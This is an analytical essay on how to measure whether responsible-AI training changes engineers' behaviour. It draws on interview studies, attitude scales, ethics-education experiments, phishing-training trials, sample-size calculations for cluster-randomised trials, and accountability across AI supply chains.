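Courses on responsible AI could test whether people choose and interpret measures well, but most of the educators interviewed for Madaio, Kapania and colleagues' (2024) *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* seem to have found this difficult. The researchers interviewed 24 educators who had developed training or other learning material for practitioners, and 16 practitioners with some experience of responsible AI. The interviewees came from 16 organisations, and the researchers found some of them through their own contacts.

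One educator explained that technical exercises are easy to mark because courses can borrow the methods of computer science. For example, a learner might calculate how many of the actual positive cases a model correctly identifies in each group of people, and the marker can check the answer. Judgement is different, the educator said, because "it's not a math test". To assess it, educators relied on "anecdotal" course evaluations and "testimonials" from learners. In Kirkpatrick's terms, they were using reactions in place of evidence of learning.

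A high mark for the calculation shows that the learner can do it when someone has already chosen the groups and the measure, but she might not have thought to compare those groups herself. She could also get full marks and still leave with a false belief. The same educator had learners reproduce research that removes gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, and worried they would conclude that a bit of linear algebra can solve gender bias.

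A testimonial is even weaker evidence. It shows that one person valued the course enough to praise it, and the educator probably selected it because it was favourable.

Judgement can be marked, but it takes an expert's time. The engineering ethics rubric that Fu wants to use scores students' analysis of a dilemma, so an expert has to read the answers. The firm with the loan data could count how many planted flaws its engineers find in an unfamiliar dataset, but an expert would have to prepare the exercise. The educators were short of time and staff, and reorganisations had moved some of their teams to other work.

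They were also under pressure to keep courses short. Many preferred live teaching in small groups, where people can argue about why a particular use of data is unfair, but their employers preferred self-study, which reaches more staff. One educator had to produce an exercise that anyone could complete in 45 minutes to an hour, and another described condensing a complicated subject into something like a five-minute talk. Courses that short have hardly any room for a practical test.

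Learners often wanted short courses too, and some asked educators to just tell them how to get through the company's ethics review. "What [learners] need is not what they want," one educator told Madaio and colleagues. This is a problem for anyone who relies on comment sheets to measure either enjoyment or usefulness. Learners may well rate a course that gives clear steps for passing the review as more useful than one that leaves them unsure which measure of fairness to choose. But the second course might prepare them better for a model that the steps don't cover.

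Testing people on responsible AI is a more reliable way to measure what they know than asking them whether they know about it. One educator recalled a colleague's finding that employees said they had heard of the company's AI principles but could not name or explain any of them. A survey that asked only whether they had heard of the principles would have overstated their knowledge.

Some practitioners also said they did not know how to raise a concern with colleagues or justify the extra work to the people in charge. Educators found it hard to teach people how to take a concern to their manager. An ordinary test would not measure these skills, so an engineer could get every calculation right and still say nothing when the release date came up.

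### Measuring attitudes

An attitude questionnaire is quicker to administer than a practical test and does not need an expert to mark it. Mirsch, Knoth and colleagues (2026) developed one for engineers, the RAISE scale, in *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering*. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 15 statements about transparency, privacy and avoiding harm. One statement is that privacy training is essential before working with AI systems. Agreeing with some of the statements lowers the score, so a person who agrees with everything does not get a high score.

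The researchers started with 54 statements and cut them to 31 with help from experts and engineering students. They collected answers from 235 people in Germany, including 140 students and 88 working people. They had expected the answers to fall into five groups, but the statements about fairness, avoiding harm and responsibility measured almost the same thing. After they merged these and dropped the statements that fitted badly, the scale matched the data acceptably. Because they revised the scale using the same answers, they recommend testing it on new people.

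A high score would show that an engineer says these principles should matter. Mirsch and colleagues say it would not show whether she can apply them to a difficult case, or whether she would act on them if she could. Most of the statements also concern AI systems that engineers use in their work. Someone who builds such systems for others faces choices that the scale does not cover, such as what to write on a dataset form.

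The scale may not be very sensitive to training either. Average scores were between 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, even after the researchers removed 38 people whose answers to other questions suggested they were trying to look good. Engineers who started at that level would have little room to improve their scores. A good course might even lower some scores, because an engineer who once agreed that every AI system should explain its reasoning might become less sure after learning that this can reduce accuracy.

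Mirsch and colleagues also asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI, responsible AI and engineering ethics, and compared the ratings with their attitudes. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.06 and 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The exception was privacy, where people who thought they knew more also cared slightly more (0.17). This is some evidence that teaching people about responsible AI will not by itself make them value it. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had tested people's knowledge, since people who rate their knowledge highly may be wrong.

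### Gains in university courses

University teachers have more time with their students than corporate trainers have with engineers, so their evaluations should be better. Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics in AI Engineering Education*, reviewed 25 studies of AI ethics teaching published between 2021 and May 2025. Twenty reported clear improvements in skills such as recognising bias or reasoning about fairness.

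Only five of the 25 studies had a control group. In the others, students might have improved because of another course or because AI was constantly in the news. Questionnaires were the most common source of data, but the studies used 17 after the teaching and only 12 before it, so some apparently had no baseline. Students' own reflections and discussions were another common source.

Some of these results are stronger evidence of learning than others. In Usher and Barak's study of an online module for science and engineering students, the average score on a knowledge test rose from 6.4 to 10.3 out of 12. Having seen such questions before may have helped students slightly, but a gain that large is good evidence that they learned the material. In a chemical engineering course, by contrast, 85 per cent of students agreed that they now understood better how to use generative AI ethically. This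 records only their opinion of their own learning, and the employees who could not name a single AI principle might also have agreed.

Longer teaching seemed to work better. Perez-Medina and colleagues saw the largest gains in full courses, which lasted up to 14 weeks, and smaller ones in workshops and single sessions. This only weakly supports the educators who resisted five-minute talks, because the studies differed in their students and measures, and students who choose a whole course on ethics may be more interested to begin with.

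The review only indirectly addresses the question a company needs to answer. It covers only university students, because the reviewers excluded teaching in organisations and bootcamps. Only eight of the 25 studies were in engineering or computing, and several concerned students' own use of chatbots, for instance to write essays, rather than how to build AI. Only three of the 88 sources of data were follow-up surveys. Even the best of these test scores therefore measured what students knew at university, before any of them had to document a real dataset for a customer under deadline pressure.

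## Whether a change in engineers' behaviour can be measured and attributed

To find out whether training changed how any of those students later worked, researchers would have to examine their work and rule out other explanations for any differences. Hardly any study of AI ethics does both. Some researchers have asked engineers about their jobs but could not isolate the effect of training. Others have isolated the effect of a code, a document or a story, but only in an exercise lasting about an hour.

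Studies of training in software companies generally have the same weakness. *A Mapping Study About Training in Industry Context in Software Engineering* (de Andrade, Siqueira and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 of them. Most were experience reports, without rigorous methods or long-term follow-up.

### What engineers report about themselves

The largest study linking ethics education to engineers' conduct is a survey by Cech and Finelli (2024), *Learning to prioritize the public good*. They asked a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States whether and where they had received training in their responsibility for public welfare, whether they had noticed ethical issues at work, and whether they had done anything about them. According to Cech's article on engineers' readiness for AI, the sample included more than 500 engineers, and those with formal ethics training from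 their education were 30 per cent more likely than the others to have noticed an issue and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action.

People can act only on what they notice. If both percentages compare all the trained engineers with all the untrained ones, the trained engineers were about 17 per cent more likely to act once they had noticed something (1.52 divided by 1.30), and the rest of the difference in how often they acted comes from noticing more.

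Cech and Finelli found the link for training in engineering classes. Training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college had comparatively little impact, so a company cannot use these figures to justify its own workshop.

Even for classes, the survey does not establish cause and effect. Students who already cared about public welfare may have chosen more ethics classes, or remembered them better. A class may also change which problems people call ethical. Two engineers could see the same gap in a dataset, and only the one who took the class might mention it in a survey about ethics. The survey also covered engineers in general, not people who build AI.

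A survey can at least reach people long after a course ends. *A longitudinal case study on the effects of an evidence-based software engineering training* (Pizard, Vallespir and Kitchenham, 2022) followed up a university course in Uruguay that taught students to use research evidence when making decisions about software. The researchers surveyed the students 7 and 21 months after the last of three yearly courses, and half of those who replied said they used the new skills. The study had no control group, and the answers were anonymous, which encourages honesty but prevented the researchers from matching a person's answers across the two surveys. A firm could solve this matching problem by giving each engineer a code that only an outside evaluator can link to earlier answers.

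### Experiments with a code of ethics and a datasheet

An experiment can deal with the problem that people choose their own training. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios. Telling some participants to consider the code had no observed effect on their answers, compared with those of a control group.

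This is decent evidence that a reminder of the code does little, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If half of the 168 participants saw the code, a comparison on one yes-or-no question would usually miss a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. Participants also only stated what they would do, without pressure from a deadline or a manager. Murphy-Hill told his university's news service (NC State, 2018) that it was still admirable for the society to maintain an up-to-date code.

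In the same experiment, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same thing themselves, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research. News stories might therefore work better, but the sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow such news may have cared more to begin with.

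Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, watched people do a task instead of asking what they would do. She published the study separately in 2021. Her 23 participants, eight of them students, received an imaginary request from a chain of jewellery shops for software to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour on camera. They also received 171 photographs of faces, which she had selected so that about 89 per cent appeared to show white people and 71 per cent men. She randomly gave 11 participants a completed copy of the datasheet, a documentation template by Gebru and colleagues. Everyone had about 25 minutes to explore the data and plan their next steps, and thought aloud while working.

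In Boyd's experiment, the participants with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often. This result is directly relevant to the firm with the loan data because it concerns the people who receive a dataset, whom most evaluations of training overlook. Part of the result was almost guaranteed, since the datasheet stated that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. But a warning is meant to make people notice a problem, and the experiment is some evidence that engineers take in a warning when it is in front of them.

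Boyd's study is weaker evidence about ordinary work. Boyd handed participants the datasheet, whereas a busy team might never open one. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. Participants also didn't have to tell the jewellery chain that its plan was a bad idea. In Kirkpatrick's terms, they showed what they could do in an exercise (Level 2), not what they do in their jobs.

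### Engineers who think ethics does not concern them

People who volunteer for a study of AI ethics may already care about it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, set out to reach people who don't. They began by observing about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation and interviewing staff between April and November 2023. The organisation's committed governance team wrote templates, trained people and coached them one to one.

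The coaching had little visible effect. One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another team filled in its assessment templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

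An evaluator who counted completed templates would have recorded that second team as a success. The researchers learned otherwise because they were there to observe and ask questions. But their account covers only one organisation, and they could not record the meetings or see what people did between them.

Nahar and colleagues suspected that well-known scandals, such as biased hiring software, no longer made an impression on people whose own products seemed harmless. They therefore used a language model to write "sticky stories", which are short, surprising accounts of severe harm caused by the participant's own system. In their example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that one lift is rarely used and puts off fixing it. That lift is the only one a disabled employee can use, and it traps him for hours.

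The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, recruited with advertisements about evaluating machine learning in general to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. Each participant looked for possible harms in a project of their own, using questions from Microsoft's assessment template. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave some participants sticky stories and others plain stories of similar length.

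| | Minutes on first task (no stories) | Minutes on second task (with stories) | New categories of harm found in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

The difference between the groups is large for such a small experiment, and random assignment makes the stories the likely cause. The two kinds of story were about equally long, so reading time alone does not explain the difference, although participants could ask for more stories and one participant spent 31 minutes on five. Time spent is an imperfect measure of engagement, because people can slow down when they are confused, but the sticky stories also led people to find more kinds of harm.

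It is much less certain whether anybody then changed a product. Two months later the researchers emailed 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories all described changes to their work, such as recruiting a more varied group of people for data collection or setting stricter standards for labelling. The three who had read plain stories reported little or nothing. People who have changed their work are more likely to answer such an email, and nobody checked what the nine had done.

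This is still the strongest of the three experiments discussed here, because the participants worked on real projects and many had no prior interest in the subject. Only two of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues were experiments, which suggests that experiments of any kind are scarce in this field. None of the three experiments discussed here measured what engineers did once back at work.

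### Phishing trials

Trials in computer security have measured changes in behaviour using the imitation phishing emails that companies send their staff. Real phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Staff who click on an imitation usually land on a page of advice. The software records every click, so an employer can run an experiment on thousands of people during their normal work.

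*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative of these trials. The trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months. The employer randomly assigned them to five groups, and everyone received one simulated phishing email a month. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw training, which was either a page of text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just clicked on.

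Employees in the training groups clicked less often, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email made far more difference. An email about a password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about a change to holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. If the employer had sent the holiday email one month and the password email the next, the click rate would have fallen by 29 percentage points without any training. The effect of the training could be separated from that of the emails only because a control group received the same emails.

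Ho and colleagues also looked at the mandatory annual security course. Employees who had taken it in the past month were no less likely to click than those who had taken it more than a year before. A firm with a yearly ethics course could run the same check on its dataset forms with almost no extra work, since employees join throughout the year and their courses fall due at different times.

The 1.7 points measure the effect of having a training policy rather than of reading the advice, because only people who clicked saw the training and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive exercise later had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than those who started one and left. Those who completed it may have been more careful already, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who finished a page of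 text showed no such advantage. An AI company would also have to choose which effect to report. The fair measure of its policy is the effect on everyone invited to the workshop, even if the effect on those who paid attention looks better.

Other trials are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months, and those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again, which suggests that training helped more as a reminder than through what it taught. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied different kinds of training and concluded that training does not work. Their sample was about 4,000 people at a financial technology firm,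 according to *Does Phishing Training Work?*, their poster on the same research.

Without a control group, such records are easy to misread. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 imitation emails that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email, and so had seen the training page, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not clicked. The training therefore appeared to make people more likely to click.

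But the people who saw the page already tended to click. After Hydari and colleagues adjusted for each person's history and for stable differences between people, having clicked raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, down from a raw gap of almost 11. No adjustment could separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the advice, because everybody who clicked was shown the page.

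An AI company would have the same problem if it sent only the teams with the worst dataset forms to its workshop. Those teams might still write worse forms than others afterwards, which would make the workshop look harmful. If the company had picked them after one unusually bad quarter, their forms would probably have improved without the workshop.

The effect at UC San Diego Health is also tiny by the standards of research on training. On the scale that Arthur and colleagues used, it is roughly 0.06 standard deviations, about a tenth of the average effect on behaviour that they found. A day-long workshop on datasets should do more than a page that people close within seconds, especially as nobody is redesigning the datasets to deceive the engineers. Even so, a firm planning an evaluation would be unwise to count on a large effect.

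### Why a click is easier to score than an ethical judgement

Nobody should click on an imitation phishing email, thousands of people receive the same one, and a computer can record whether each person clicked, with no need for interpretation. It is harder to judge whether a team was right to use the loan data. The answer depends on what the model is for, what other data existed and how the team planned to make up for the missing applicants, and two sensible experts might disagree. No two teams face quite the same decision, and a team that never considered the question may leave no record of that.

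Even clicks can be misleading. In the first months at UC San Diego Health, Microsoft's security software opened some of the links itself, and the researchers had to remove those clicks from the data. A missing click is also ambiguous. In the university data, people opened only about 35 per cent of the emails for which the system tracked opening, and reported fewer than 6 per cent of all emails as suspicious, so most people who didn't click had probably just ignored the message.

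Jayatilaka and colleagues also point out that an employee who reports every email as suspicious will catch all the phishing but waste the security team's time. They recommend including harmless emails in the test so that the evaluator can calculate how well people tell them apart from phishing.

The same calculation would work for dataset forms. Suppose one team writes a serious warning on 80 per cent of the datasets that need one and 20 per cent of those that do not. A second team writes one on 95 per cent of the datasets that need it and 90 per cent of those that do not, so readers soon learn to skip its warnings. A count of warnings would rank the second team higher. The usual index of sensitivity converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve, then subtracts the position for datasets that do not need a warning from the position for those that do. This gives the first team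 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and the second 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36.

To use the index, though, somebody has to know which datasets need a warning. The firm could borrow the main idea of the phishing tests and occasionally put a dataset with a known flaw into a team's normal queue to see whether anybody noticed. This would give many teams the same problem while they believed they were doing ordinary work.

Such a test has drawbacks that an email does not. A team might spend days on the planted dataset, and the firm would have to reveal the flaw before anyone used the data in a product. Staff may also resent the deception. UC San Diego Health told its employees in advance about the tests and said the results would not affect their employment. An AI company would need to make and keep the same promise.

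### Records that an AI company already has

A company that does not want to plant tests can look at records its teams already produce. Any of these records can be misleading, especially if managers set targets based on them.

| Record | What it could show | How people could game it | What to check instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | The team compared error rates for different groups before release | Add a test so lenient that every model passes | What the team did after a test failed |
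| Completed documentation | The team wrote down the dataset's limits | Paste in stock phrases, or fill in the form after the decision | Expert ratings of the content, and whether the form is older than the decision |
| Issues raised | Engineers voice their concerns | Report trivial issues, or discourage serious ones | What happened to a random sample of issues, and which ones engineers kept to themselves |
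| Launches changed | A concern altered the product | Label an ordinary delay as an ethical one, or propose a feature in order to drop it | Dated plans from before and after someone raised the concern |

The repository, where a team stores its code and every change to it, is the easiest source to use. It records when somebody added a fairness test and whether the model passed, but not the conversation in which the team decided that a gap of five points was acceptable. An evaluator who used only the repository would also miss an engineer who talked her colleagues out of a bad idea before anyone wrote code.

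Documentation shows more of the engineers' reasoning, but when it was written can matter as much as what it says. The team that Nahar and colleagues saw filling in templates for its clients may have written good answers too late to influence anything. Interviewing the people who fill in the forms can help to explain vague answers. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers had 14 practitioners at a large technology company answer questions from Datasheets for Datasets, and interviewed them. This takes too long to do for every dataset, but a firm could do it for a few each quarter.

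Engineers may keep issues to themselves, and many workplaces seem to encourage this. In a survey by the Royal Academy of Engineering, more than a third of British engineers and technicians said their organisation's culture discouraged raising bad news. About 36 per cent agreed that being a team player means not raising concerns or objections. Engineers at such a company could learn from an ethics course to see more problems and still record no more of them in the log.

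A changed launch is the most convincing of the four, because delays cost money and few teams would accept one for show. But such changes are rare and usually have several causes. A product team might drop a feature after an ethical objection, a bad sales forecast and a legal warning in the same week. The evaluator would have to work out whether the objection made a difference.

### When coding agents write much of the code

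All of these records are harder to interpret if the engineers did not produce them. Coding agents are AI systems that write, test and revise software with little supervision. Suppose the firm's head of data adds a line to the agents' standing instructions telling them to compare error rates for men and women before every release. The repository will soon contain many such comparisons, and an evaluator who does not know about the instruction might credit the workshop for them. Similarly, an evaluator at UC San Diego Health might have blamed employees for clicks that Microsoft's software made.

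Customers may well benefit from the instruction, as they would from an automatic check in the release software. But if the firm wants to know whether the workshop changed its engineers, it has to separate what they did from what the agents did, and the name on a code change may not be enough to show who made it.

Forms have the same problem. An agent can draft a fluent list of limitations for any dataset, so polished writing is no longer a sign that somebody thought about the data. The draft may also leave out the most important limitation. For example, an agent given only the loan file might not mention that rejected applicants are missing, and the engineer who knows where the file came from would have to add this.

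In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, one participant who had plain generated stories asked whether they could just copy and paste one as the answer. Another wrote only that the harms were those "mentioned in the generated scenarios". An evaluator who saw a pasted story on a finished form could easily have mistaken it for the participant's own idea.

The agents' logs could also improve measurement. If the company keeps them, it may be able to see what an engineer asked for and which drafts she corrected or rejected. Engineers who accepted every draft form unchanged before the workshop might afterwards ask who was missing from the data and add the answer. The share of drafts in which an engineer added or corrected a real limit would be a much better measure of behaviour than the share of datasets with a form. The company could easily combine this measure with a planted test, removing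 a known limit from a draft to see whether the engineer puts it back.

Engineers could game this measure too, by making token edits, and many would object to an employer reading everything they type to an agent. The agents also change, and if the supplier releases a version that adds the right warnings by itself, the workshop will have little left to improve.

A company might want AI to rate the forms as well, since experts are expensive. Nahar and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of 30 stories with a researcher's. The two agreed completely on whether a story was concrete, and closely on whether it was relevant or surprising. They agreed much less on whether the harm was severe, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. In every disagreement, the model rated a plain story too generously. Severity takes more judgement to rate than the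 other qualities, so a company should compare the model's ratings with an expert's before relying on them.

### How many teams a trial would need

Suppose the firm asks independent experts to review decisions to share or use a dataset, and to judge whether the team recorded an important limitation of the data. Teams currently do so in 20 per cent of decisions. The firm hopes the workshop will raise this to 30 per cent, and wants to test the workshop in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole teams to the workshop or to a control group.

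Chance alone will make the two groups differ a little, so the firm decides how much risk of error to accept. It sets significance at 5 per cent, which is the chance that the trial will wrongly find an effect if the workshop has none. The difference between the groups must then be at least 1.96 standard errors in either direction to be significant. The firm also sets power at 80 per cent, so that the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the hoped-for effect if it exists. To reach that power, the expected difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the significance threshold.

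If every decision were independent of the others, the number needed in each group (or arm) would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)²

The first part is 7.84. The second part, 0.37, measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary at rates of 20 and 30 per cent. The last part, 0.01, is the square of the difference the firm wants to detect. The result is just over 290, so the firm needs 291 decisions per arm.

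Decisions by the same team are not independent, however. A team with a careful leader will tend to record limits every time, and a team in a hurry will tend not to. Statisticians describe this with an intra-team correlation, which is 0 if teammates' decisions are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose it is 0.1, and the experts examine ten decisions from each team. The number of decisions then has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

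1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

Multiplying 291 by 1.9 gives 553 decisions per arm. At ten decisions per team, that is 56 teams per arm, or 112 teams and 1,120 decisions in total. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each decision, the judging alone will take 560 hours.

Examining more decisions from each team reduces the number of teams needed, but only up to a point. With 50 decisions per team, the design effect rises to 5.9 and the firm still needs 35 teams per arm. It needs at least 30 however many decisions it examines, because the extra decisions only add information about the same teams. A firm with a dozen data teams, six in each arm, could reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 20 per cent to more than half.

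Anything else that makes measurement harder also raises the number of teams needed. Suppose the experts miss a fifth of the genuine limits that teams record, and wrongly give credit for a tenth of the decisions where the team recorded nothing useful. True rates of 20 and 30 per cent will then appear as 24 and 31 per cent. The firm needs 121 teams per arm instead of 56 to detect this smaller gap. It would need almost none of these extra teams if it were measuring clicks on an email, which can be recorded with very little error.

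Coding agents could have a similar effect. If each team gives its agents its own standing instructions, the agents may treat all of that team's datasets the same way, which would make decisions within the team more alike. If the correlation between decisions within a team were 0.5 instead of 0.1, a study would need about 160 teams per arm.

If the workshop raised the share of good decisions from 20 to only 21.7 per cent, the 1.7-point difference taken from the phishing trial, the firm would need about 9,000 decisions per arm before the design effect and about 1,700 teams after it. Few companies launch enough products to detect a change in a rare outcome. To detect a doubling in the share of launches that teams change, from 2 to 4 per cent, the firm would need about 1,140 launches per arm, again before the design effect.

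### Contamination and staggered roll-out

The firm assigns whole teams because colleagues influence one another. If it trained half of each team, the trained engineers would show the others how to fill in the form, and the two halves would soon produce similar forms. Assigning whole teams reduces this contamination but does not end it, because engineers still move between teams, copy good forms from other teams and share advice with them.

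Contamination makes a useful workshop look less effective than it is. Suppose a quarter of the benefit reaches the control teams, so their rate rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent while the trained teams reach 30. The firm now needs just over 100 teams per arm to detect the difference. It could instead assign whole departments to training or control, since people in different departments talk less, but it has fewer departments than teams. It should at least record who moves between teams and which teams copy forms from others, so that it can tell an ineffective workshop from one whose lessons spread.

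Managers may also refuse to leave half of the teams untrained. A staggered roll-out avoids this by training every team, in random order. With 112 teams, the firm might train 28 in each of four quarters. In the first three quarters, it can compare trained teams with those still waiting, and it also has figures for every team from before its workshop.

The firm has to compare trained teams with teams still waiting for training in the same quarter, because both then have the same head of data and the same coding agents. If it compared all decisions before training with all decisions after it, most of the "after" decisions would come from later in the year. A new head of data who arrived in the summer, or a better coding agent, would then make the workshop look more effective than it was.

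Teams in the last group wait nine months for training, and in that time they may pick up the lessons from colleagues or put off writing good forms until somebody shows them how. The effect of the training may also fade, so that teams trained in the first quarter have slipped back by the time the last group attends. The firm can check for this by comparing teams trained three months ago with teams trained nine months ago, but with 28 teams in each group it would detect only a steep decline.

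## Whether results can be traced across teams and firms

Even if the trained teams in such a trial write better forms, nobody outside the firm has benefited yet. The workshop was meant to stop models trained on unsuitable data from rejecting loan applicants who would have repaid. Those applicants deal with a bank, which may have bought its model from one company that bought its data from another. To show a result at Kirkpatrick's fourth level, an evaluator has to decide whose losses to count and then find someone who can observe them.

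### Whose results count

The results Kirkpatrick described, such as lower staff turnover, benefited the company that paid for the course, and the company already kept records of them. The people an AI ethics course should protect are mostly outside the company, which may have no records about them.

A good decision can therefore look like a loss to every business involved. Suppose the form warns that the loan data omits rejected applicants, so a model developer buys better data elsewhere. The firm offering the original data loses a sale, the developer loses a month, and the bank may pay more for its software. The main beneficiaries are applicants the model would otherwise have refused, and they will never hear of the form. Kirkpatrick Partners lets the main stakeholders agree in advance on what counts as success, but a training department usually consults managers and clients, so somebody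 would have to represent the applicants.

A harm can also move to another company instead of disappearing. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes an engineer whose team was asked to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report anyone who took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Her employer lost a customer, but whether the workers benefited depends on whether the client found another supplier. An evaluator who looked only at her employer's products could not tell.

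Even the people a system affects may gain in one respect and lose in another. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, cites studies in which gains in privacy made systems less fair. For example, a bank that deletes applicants' ethnicity to protect their privacy can no longer easily check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. An evaluator who chooses fairness as the result to measure should also track something the training might make worse.

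### What an evaluator could count

For the loan model, there are at least four candidates for a Level 4 measure.

| Measure | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error gap: how much more often the model is wrong about one group than another | The bank, if it records applicants' groups and learns who repaid | The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid |
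| Incidents: recorded cases of harm | The bank's staff, and the public if someone reports the case | The count depends on how hard people look |
| Complaints | The bank and its regulator | People rarely complain about a model they do not know exists |
| Audit findings | The auditor and whoever hired her | Stricter audits find more faults |

The error gap is the measure closest to the harm, but the bank can calculate it only if it knows whether each applicant would repay. It learns this about the people it lends to but not about those it turns away, which is the same gap in the records that made the loan data unsuitable. The bank could get the missing information by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, but this would cost money and only the bank could do it.

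A rejected applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot tell that the model refuses people like her more often than it should. Complaints may therefore stay low while the gap in error rates between groups grows.

Incident reports tend to rise after good training, which can hide a real improvement. Suppose a system harms 100 people a year and staff recognise and report 20 of the cases. After training, it harms 80 people, and staff who now know what to look for report 40 per cent of the cases, or 32. Harm has fallen by a fifth, but reports have risen by 60 per cent. An evaluator can avoid this problem by having an independent reviewer apply the same criteria to the same number of randomly chosen decisions every year, because the reviewer's chance of finding a harm does not depend on how alert the staff are.

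Public counts of incidents have the same weakness on a larger scale. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors review submissions, and the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Neither number is a rate, because neither comes with a count of the AI systems in use. Stanford HAI adds that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time. A company could not expect to detect the effect of one workshop in these figures.

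### How firms divide the work

The firm with the loan data is a data supplier. A model developer trains a model on that data, an application builder puts the model into a product such as lending software, and a deployer, here the bank, uses the product on real people.

Real supply chains are more complicated. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations. They describe a network rather than a line because many organisations play several roles and information may also flow backwards, for instance when a developer improves its model with data from users. Their map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large companies where the search began, so it may well omit a small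 firm that sells loan records to a handful of customers.

Nobody in such a network sees all of it. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with in turn. By that rule, the firm with the loan data would know the model developer and might know the application builder. It would not know the bank, which holds nearly all the evidence about results.

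Cobbe and colleagues point out that if a face recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, every application built on it will have the same problem. The companies that built them may notice only when something odd happens, and may then struggle to work out where the fault arose. The chain of suppliers can also change, because providers update their models and an application may call on different services depending on the data it receives. An evaluator who has traced the loan model's suppliers might therefore have to repeat the work a few months later.

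Results are also hard to trace in products built on language models. Each company involved can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each company can see only its own. If a bank's chatbot gives worse advice to one group of customers, the bank can check its own instructions but not those that the application builder or the model developer added.

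Sometimes no single part is faulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not know of a risk: a supplier may keep quiet for commercial reasons, a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. The loan data illustrates the third, since the records are accurate and the harm begins only when the bank applies a model trained on them to everyone who applies for a loan.

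### Engineers who expect someone else to act

Even when a warning reaches the right company, someone there has to think it is their job to respond. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm, but nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

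One of Widder and Nafus's participants, whose work many others could build on, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstration software for machine translation, expected the next engineer to know about bias. He told them: "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side." The technical lead of a company that made virtual reality software for the defence industry worked closer to the client, but was glad to have programme managers between him and the users.

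The interviews also reveal a problem with evaluating training by the quality of documentation. Engineers often saw model cards as low-status work, and some teams handed them to contractors. An evaluator who rated a contractor's card would be judging the work of someone who may never have attended the workshop.

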